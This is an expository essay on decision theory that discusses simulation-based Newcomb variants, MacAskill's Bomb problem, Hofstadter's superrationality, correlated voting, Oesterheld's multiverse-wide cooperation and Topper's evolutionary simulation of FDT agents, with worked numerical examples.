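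In the top row, as the number of players grows, she is less likely to be the simulation, but the simulation fills more boxes, so she has a smaller chance of a larger prize. In the middle row, her chance of being the simulation and her chance of being the player she cares about fall at the same rate, and the sign never changes. Adding players reverses the verdict only in the bottom row, at 1,000 players. In that row, what she cares about depends on where she is, so she worries about losing her own $1,000 in every room but about only one of the boxes.

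Extra simulations can also weaken the case for taking one box. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations for one real player and goes by the majority. An agent who is sure she takes one box expects the other two simulations to do the same, so her own vote changes nothing. She is probably a simulation, but if she is the real player, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so she has a reason to take both. Under CDT, she can keep to a policy of almost always taking one box only if she takes both about once in every 6,000 times, which leaves just enough chance that the other two votes split and hers matters. An agent who treats all four runs as a single choice compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, regardless of the number of simulations.

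### The Bomb problem

The Bomb problem, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is the hardest case for linking an agent's choice to that of her simulation. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor had an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect and will face no later predictors.

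Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing a trillion dollars. If her policy on seeing the bomb is to take Left, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and put no bomb in it, so her expected loss is 10¹² × 10⁻²⁴ dollars, or a trillionth of a dollar. If her policy is to take Right, she loses $100. Left remains the better policy unless burning is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

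FDT therefore recommends Left, even though the agent can see the bomb, while CDT and EDT both recommend Right. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best outcome.

Demski replies that the agent is like a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, and that losing doesn't show the bet was foolish. Other commenters point out that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, since the agent is already safe in the city by then. These replies explain why someone would want to have been the kind of agent who takes Left, but they offer little comfort to an agent who sees the bomb and can still take Right.

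### What the simulation sees

Wei Dai, commenting on MacAskill's post, pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, she took Left, and the predictor should have put no bomb there. In that case, a real agent who sees a bomb is facing the predictor's one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. She can take Right and still follow a policy of taking Left when she sees no bomb, and UDT also recommends this.

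If the simulated agent did see a bomb, a person who sees one can't be sure that she is real. Dai imagines that she cares only about this instance of herself. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so nothing she does matters to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her, so she takes Right.

According to Dai, UDT can't express this kind of concern because its values apply to whole histories of the world, which don't mark anyone as "me". It can count one copy's welfare more than another's, but the weights have to stay the same whatever the agent observes. He thinks this is a problem for applying UDT to people, who plausibly do care about themselves in this way. He is less worried about AI systems, since nobody needs to build them with such values.

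Another reader objected that even this selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking Left. Dai agreed, but replied that she hadn't bound herself, and that he didn't know how to show that she would be wrong to take Right. The same conflict can arise without predictors. Before being copied, a person would want one copy to give up a scoop of ice cream so that the other can have two. Afterwards, the copy with the scoop may prefer to keep it.

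A person who cares about the real agent's fate may still take Right under CDT. One commenter argued that anyone who sees the bomb is almost certainly a simulation and should take Left to save the real person $100. This is true only if she expects to take Left, because then the real person almost never sees a bomb. If she expects to take Right, both the simulation and the real person see one, and she is equally likely to be either. Taking Left would then have a 50% chance of saving $100 and a 50% chance of burning someone to death, so she takes Right. As with the absent-minded driver, each choice makes sense to someone who expects to make it, so she can end up following the policy that is worse when judged in advance.

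### Knowing that one is not a simulation

A critic of FDT rejects the whole approach, arguing that he knows he is conscious and we can stipulate that the predictor's simulation is not. If so, *s* is zero.

One reply is that a simulation this different would be a poor predictor. If consciousness affects the agent's choice, a simulation without it will sometimes choose differently. If consciousness doesn't affect her choice, the simulation will also go through the steps of "I know I am conscious, so I must be real" and take both boxes, so the predictor will leave box B empty.

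This reply shows that the agent and the simulation return the same answer, but not that she might be the simulation. A CDT agent who is certain that she is conscious and that simulations are not can therefore accept the reply and still take both boxes. FDT doesn't require her to be unsure which one she is, because it links the two outputs even if only one of the two is conscious. The objection therefore weakens the appeal to self-locating uncertainty more than it weakens FDT, which the critic was attacking.

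The other difficulty is that many predictors do not simulate anyone. Some rely only on correlation, and even a predictor who reasons carefully about the agent's program may do so with a page of notes. It is hard for the agent to believe that she might be a page of notes. Some readers answer that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something might depend only on how it behaves. If a prediction always matches her act, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself.

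One decision theorist is tempted to count all equally good ways of predicting a person as equally instances of her, and equally conscious. He likes the simplicity of having one test for both what depends on her choice and who she might be. Another reader prefers to keep the two questions separate, because something can depend on a person's choice without being an instance she might be. If the two questions are the same, an agent has to work out which predictions depend on her choice before she can assign a value to *s*.

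## Groups whose members share only a way of reasoning

A voter in a national election knows which voter she is and can be fairly sure that no other voter is a copy of her. If the other voters' choices are linked to hers, it can only be because they reason in the same way. This is the framework-wide reading, and writers have used it to argue for voting and even for helping strangers so far away that no signal will ever reach them.

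### Hofstadter's twenty players

The idea is older than FDT. Hofstadter (1985) asks whether the way out of the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union lies in each person's recognition of "our own typicality". His June 1983 column applies this thought to games and calls the result superrationality. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a simplified version of a game that Hofstadter played with friends and colleagues. Twenty people who can't communicate each send back the letter C or D. Each C gives $2 to every other player, and each D gives $5 to its sender. The players care only about their own money.

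Sending D earns an agent $5 more than sending C whatever the others do, so twenty CDT agents all send D and get $5 each. If all twenty had sent C, each would have got $38.

In one version, the players learn from the letter that they are all rational. If the problem has one rational answer, a player who reasons her way to it will give the same answer as everyone else. The only possible results are then $38 each and $5 each, so she sends C. Hofstadter compares this to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who all get 39 because they work out the answer rather than choose it.

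The argument assumes that the players have the same information, that they all know they are rational, and that there is only one rational answer. A CDT agent could accept all three assumptions and still send D, because she thinks D is the answer every rational player will reach. She agrees that the players will all choose the same option, but she doesn't think this gives her a reason to choose the option that is better if everyone chooses it.

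A mailing-list post, *Superrationality*, objects that rational players must consider every constraint on their choice, while superrational reasoning considers only one. The post puts more weight on Hofstadter's failure to persuade his own friends and colleagues, and on the lack of experts using the idea twenty years later. The failure to persuade his friends matters to someone actually playing, because if they didn't reason as he did, a player can't count on nineteen linked choices. But she needs only three, since sending C costs her $5 and brings her $2 for each other player whose choice is linked to hers.

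Some game theorists have since taken up the idea. In 2013, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass defined two tests for the outcomes of games whose players assume that their strategies depend on one another. Fourny (2017) proves that superrational outcomes pass both tests in symmetric games, where the players' positions are interchangeable. One test, individual rationality, requires that every player get at least as much as she could guarantee herself. In Hofstadter's game, sending D guarantees a player $5 whatever the others do. This holds even when everyone sends D, so the best outcome in which everyone acts alike is worth at least $5. But most groups are not symmetric, and identical reasoning doesn't help players who need to choose differently, as in the penny anti-correlation game.

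### How many votes come with hers

Suppose voting costs a woman $20 in time and travel, and her side's victory is worth $10,000 to her. One vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, so her own vote is worth a tenth of a cent. If each extra vote adds the same small chance, the value of voting depends on how many others she treats as linked:

| Linked voters | Net votes for her side | Value to her | After the $20 cost |
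|---|---|---|---|
| Only herself | 1 | $0.001 | About −$20 |
| 100,000, all on her side | 100,000 | $100 | +$80 |
| 100,000, split 52 to 48 | 4,000 | $4 | −$16 |
| Only the 52,000 on her side of that split | 52,000 | $52 | +$32 |

The last two rows describe the same 100,000 people. If they all share a way of deciding whether to vote for their preferred side, the voter's decision to vote also brings out 48,000 opponents, and she should stay at home. Voting would be worthwhile for her only if the split were wider than 60 to 40. But if the shared reasoning is "supporters of our side should turn out", her opponents aren't using it, and she should vote.

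Her opponents can make the second argument too. Each of the 48,000 links only the votes on their own side, values them at $48, and votes because doing so yields a gain of $28. When both sides do this, the larger side leads by only 4,000 votes. Compared with everyone staying at home, each person on the larger side is $16 worse off and each person on the smaller side is $24 worse off. As with the eight groups in the payment game, when people link their choices only to those of their own group, the groups remain in a prisoner's dilemma with each other.

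Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents "form successful voting coalitions in elections", but their example avoids this difficulty. An agent can pay $1,000 to reach a voting booth and will receive $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. All ten are FDT agents, and this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each member recognizes that the others will reason as she does, so she votes and makes a net gain of $999,000.

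No one opposes the ten, and they all want the same outcome and would give up the same amount to get it. A CDT agent would also vote if she thought there was more than a one in a thousand chance that all nine others would. Even if she thought they were deciding independently, she would only need to believe that each had about a 47% chance of voting. The example shows how a group with a common aim can avoid a self-fulfilling expectation of failure. It doesn't show how FDT agents should vote when they disagree about who should win.

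A wider link can also include votes that don't count in her election. One Swede who had never voted in a general election decided to start because, in a large enough universe, there are societies of people who think as he does. If they all stay at home, their democracies collapse. This gives him no reason to vote unless he cares what happens in those societies. The woman with the $20 journey cares about one election, so a billion distant voters who reason as she does add nothing to the value of her vote.

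### Helping distant agents who want something else

Oesterheld's main argument is about agents who do care about distant places. He assumes a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to contain many agents who can never interact. One of them wants only to reduce suffering, and very little suffering is left where she lives. She can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or build a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values.

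Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art and interesting events lives in a world full of both, but also full of suffering that she could easily relieve. Neither agent can affect or observe the other. But if they reason alike, each can expect that the other is more likely to help if she does, and both may end up better off.

Members of these groups differ in both their acts and their values. Their answers are supposed to be correlated on a more general question, which is whether an agent should help other value systems when doing so sets back her own very little. Oesterheld thinks people are quite good at seeing such correlations. Suppose Anna injures her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. If Bob then injures his left arm, we expect him to bandage that arm, not his right one or Anna's. We can predict this because we know the reason for Anna's act. An act done only for some reason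 X is no evidence about what people who don't know or care about X will do, so there is no point in cooperating superrationally with nineteen people who dismiss superrationality.

This is also why an agent can't make an exception for himself, just as the copy in room 417 of the payment game couldn't. If Dennis prefers the rule "cooperate unless your name is Dennis" because it suits him, Dana will prefer an exception for Dana for the same reason.

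Nobody can observe the distant agents, so the evidence for a correlation is indirect. Oesterheld argues that agents can share a decision theory while differing in most other ways. Two followers of evidential decision theory (EDT), for example, can have different values and different ways of estimating probabilities. He therefore expects many kinds of agents to share a decision theory. He also argues that weak correlations are enough. Even if 99.99% of agents have no correlation with a given agent, there might still be a billion who do. If her cooperating raises the probability that each of those cooperates by one percentage point, she can expect ten million more cooperators.

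Large numbers help only if enough of that cooperation benefits her values. Suppose each of the billion agents can give up 1 unit to create 100 units, shared equally among all the value systems in the group. If every agent has a different value system, the ten million extra cooperators produce only 1 unit for hers, which offsets the unit she gave up. If there are just a thousand value systems, they produce a million units for hers. About 10,000 of the extra cooperators share her values and give up a unit each, so her values still gain about 990,000 units. The argument therefore works only if there are many correlated agents for each value system, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that number.

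An agent might also worry that some others are less likely to cooperate if she does. Oesterheld replies that a large group can't consist mostly of opposites. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always match. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs in a group of *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)). For 1,001 agents, the lower limit is −1/4,000. He admits that the implications for any one agent depend on the probabilities she assigns to the possible covariances.

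The argument can rest on EDT as well as on theories like FDT. It is easier to make under EDT, where any correlation is enough. If two approximations of one theory count as different functions, as Kollin argues, a 1% correlation between them may not count as a link under FDT. CDT gives the argument less support, because an agent who binds her own future copies to cooperate doesn't bind strangers who share only her way of reasoning.

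Oesterheld concludes that everyone in such a group should maximize the same weighted sum of all the members' values, with weights that share the gains equally. A member should even help agents who can't help her, because her choice may correlate with the choices of agents who can help her but whom she can't help. In practice, he recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also wants our descendants, including any superintelligent AI systems, to reason correctly about decision theory, since they will be better placed to work out what distant agents value. Most of these recommendations would also appeal to people who reject his argument.

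### Recognizing one's own kind

If the members of a group can meet, they may be able to tell who reasons as they do. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates a population of 10,000 agents who meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. At the start, a third of the agents always cooperate, a third always defect, as CDT agents would, and a third follow FDT.

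Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is correct 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first round, FDT agents earn 6.8 on average, defectors 6.1, and cooperators 3.1. After every generation of 100 rounds, 1% of the agents die and 1% reproduce, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% change type at random.

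FDT takes over the population in this case. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defect and do no better than the defectors. They start to win when its accuracy reaches about 65%. If CDT agents begin with a large majority, FDT still takes over, but only if agents also change type at random. Otherwise, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stays at about nine to one.

An agent learns from the signal whether she has met someone of her own type, but Topper assumes that a shared type creates a link. Two FDT agents who receive the same signal and know the same population figures are certain to choose the same way. The simulation shows that this link would be profitable, but it doesn't show that followers of one theory would have it. Agents with no decision theory, who just follow a fixed rule of cooperating with anyone who seems to be of their own type, could earn just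 as much.

Topper describes FDT as invulnerable to invasion, but none of the competing types can imitate an FDT agent. Suppose a new type gives off the FDT signal and always defects. Against an FDT agent, it earns 10 when the signal makes that agent cooperate and 4 otherwise, averaging 9.4, while FDT agents average 6.7 against each other. The imitators would therefore spread until the signal was no longer worth trusting.

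### Building a procedure to share

A different proposal, from a LessWrong discussion of Soares's notes, is that agents should build an algorithm from their common knowledge rather than look for one they already share. A procedure that uses everything an agent has seen is unique to that agent, but one that ignores almost all of it may never reach a decision with the time and memory available. The best amount of information to use lies between these extremes and depends on who is trying to coordinate, so the proposal relies on the common knowledge of that group.

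The proposal calls the resulting procedure an adjudicator. Each agent allows it some influence over what she does, but it doesn't belong to any one of them. If everyone knows how much influence the others allow, the adjudicator can use that information too. It then covers those who are known to follow it, so the members don't have to discover its scope.

Suppose 100,000 supporters of one party all know the figures in the voting example, but each knows only her own cost of voting. An adjudicator who can't see these costs can still choose a policy. Each extra vote is worth a tenth of a cent to each of 100,000 people, or $100 altogether, so someone who didn't yet know her own cost would want the policy "vote if it costs you less than $100". Under this policy, a supporter who lives nearby votes and one who would lose $200 in wages stays at home, though both follow the same procedure. If everyone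 knows that only 15,000 supporters will follow it, the cut-off falls to $15, and a supporter with a $20 journey should stay at home.

The members still need a reason to follow the adjudicator. In the group of ten, each vote is essential, so even a CDT agent will comply if she expects the other nine to. In the national election, ignoring the recommendation would save her $20 and cost her a tenth of a cent. If her decision to comply is linked to everyone else's, she should comply, but the adjudicator was supposed to supply that link. Otherwise, she needs an enforceable promise or some loyalty to the group.

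### Different evidence, skill and descriptions

The main objection to the framework-wide reading is that two people can follow the same theory and still decide differently. They may have different evidence, differ in reasoning ability, or describe the problem in different terms.

Oesterheld adds a postal worker to Hofstadter's game to show how evidence can break the link between one player's choice and the others'. A player is about to post her C when the postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will send D. Her own choice is now very little evidence about theirs. She can expect $2 for sending C and $7 for sending D, so she changes her card. The others have all heard similar predictions and reasoned in the same way. If all twenty players had resolved beforehand to send C whatever the postal worker said, they would have received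 $38 each.

An updateless player can therefore keep the link by ignoring the prediction, and an adjudicator can do the same by leaving private messages out of its input. Hofstadter avoids the problem by assuming everyone has the same information. In ordinary life, people usually know something about how others behave, which is one reason Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few uses on Earth.

Differences in skill are harder to ignore. Topper discusses a game in which everyone tries to guess two thirds of the average guess, using numbers from 0 to 100. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33.3. If they all realize this, the best guess is 22.2, and so on down to 0. A player who treats everyone's guess as linked to hers should guess 0. But when a Danish newspaper ran the game with 19,196 people, the winning guess was 21.6, which puts the average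 at about 32.4. Many of the players may have used the same method but stopped at different steps.

Suppose players in a game try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. One player thinks that half the others will match whatever she guesses, while the rest average 32.4, so her best guess is 16.2. She needs to know how many people reason as far as she does, and she can't infer that from the fact that they use the same method.

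Oesterheld's argument works even if agents differ greatly in skill, because it needs only a slight correlation with each of a great many agents. With a single opponent, the correlation has to be much stronger. With Topper's payoffs, cooperating is better only if the other player matches her choice more than 75% of the time. That rate has to hold for this particular choice, because a program might agree with hers on 90% of all possible problems and still be uncorrelated with it on this one.

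Two voters with the same evidence may both calculate perfectly and still reach opposite answers because they describe the decision differently. One may ask "should people who reason like me vote?" and the other "should supporters of my side vote?" Oesterheld compares this difficulty to one in Kant's ethics, where a person must state the principle behind an act before asking whether everyone could follow it, and nobody seems to know exactly how to state it. He expects the question about correlations to have a correct answer that would follow from a full theory of induction and decision-making. No such theory exists yet, so his agents have to rely on intuition. Topper's agents never face the problem, because they all apply one formula to a game that someone else has described for them.

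An adjudicator does better here, provided its members can communicate. A party could announce the question, the figures and the $100 cut-off, so that its supporters all describe the problem the same way and don't make their own mistakes in solving it. Agents in distant parts of the universe can't make such an announcement. They share only what each can work out about the others, and they may describe even that differently.
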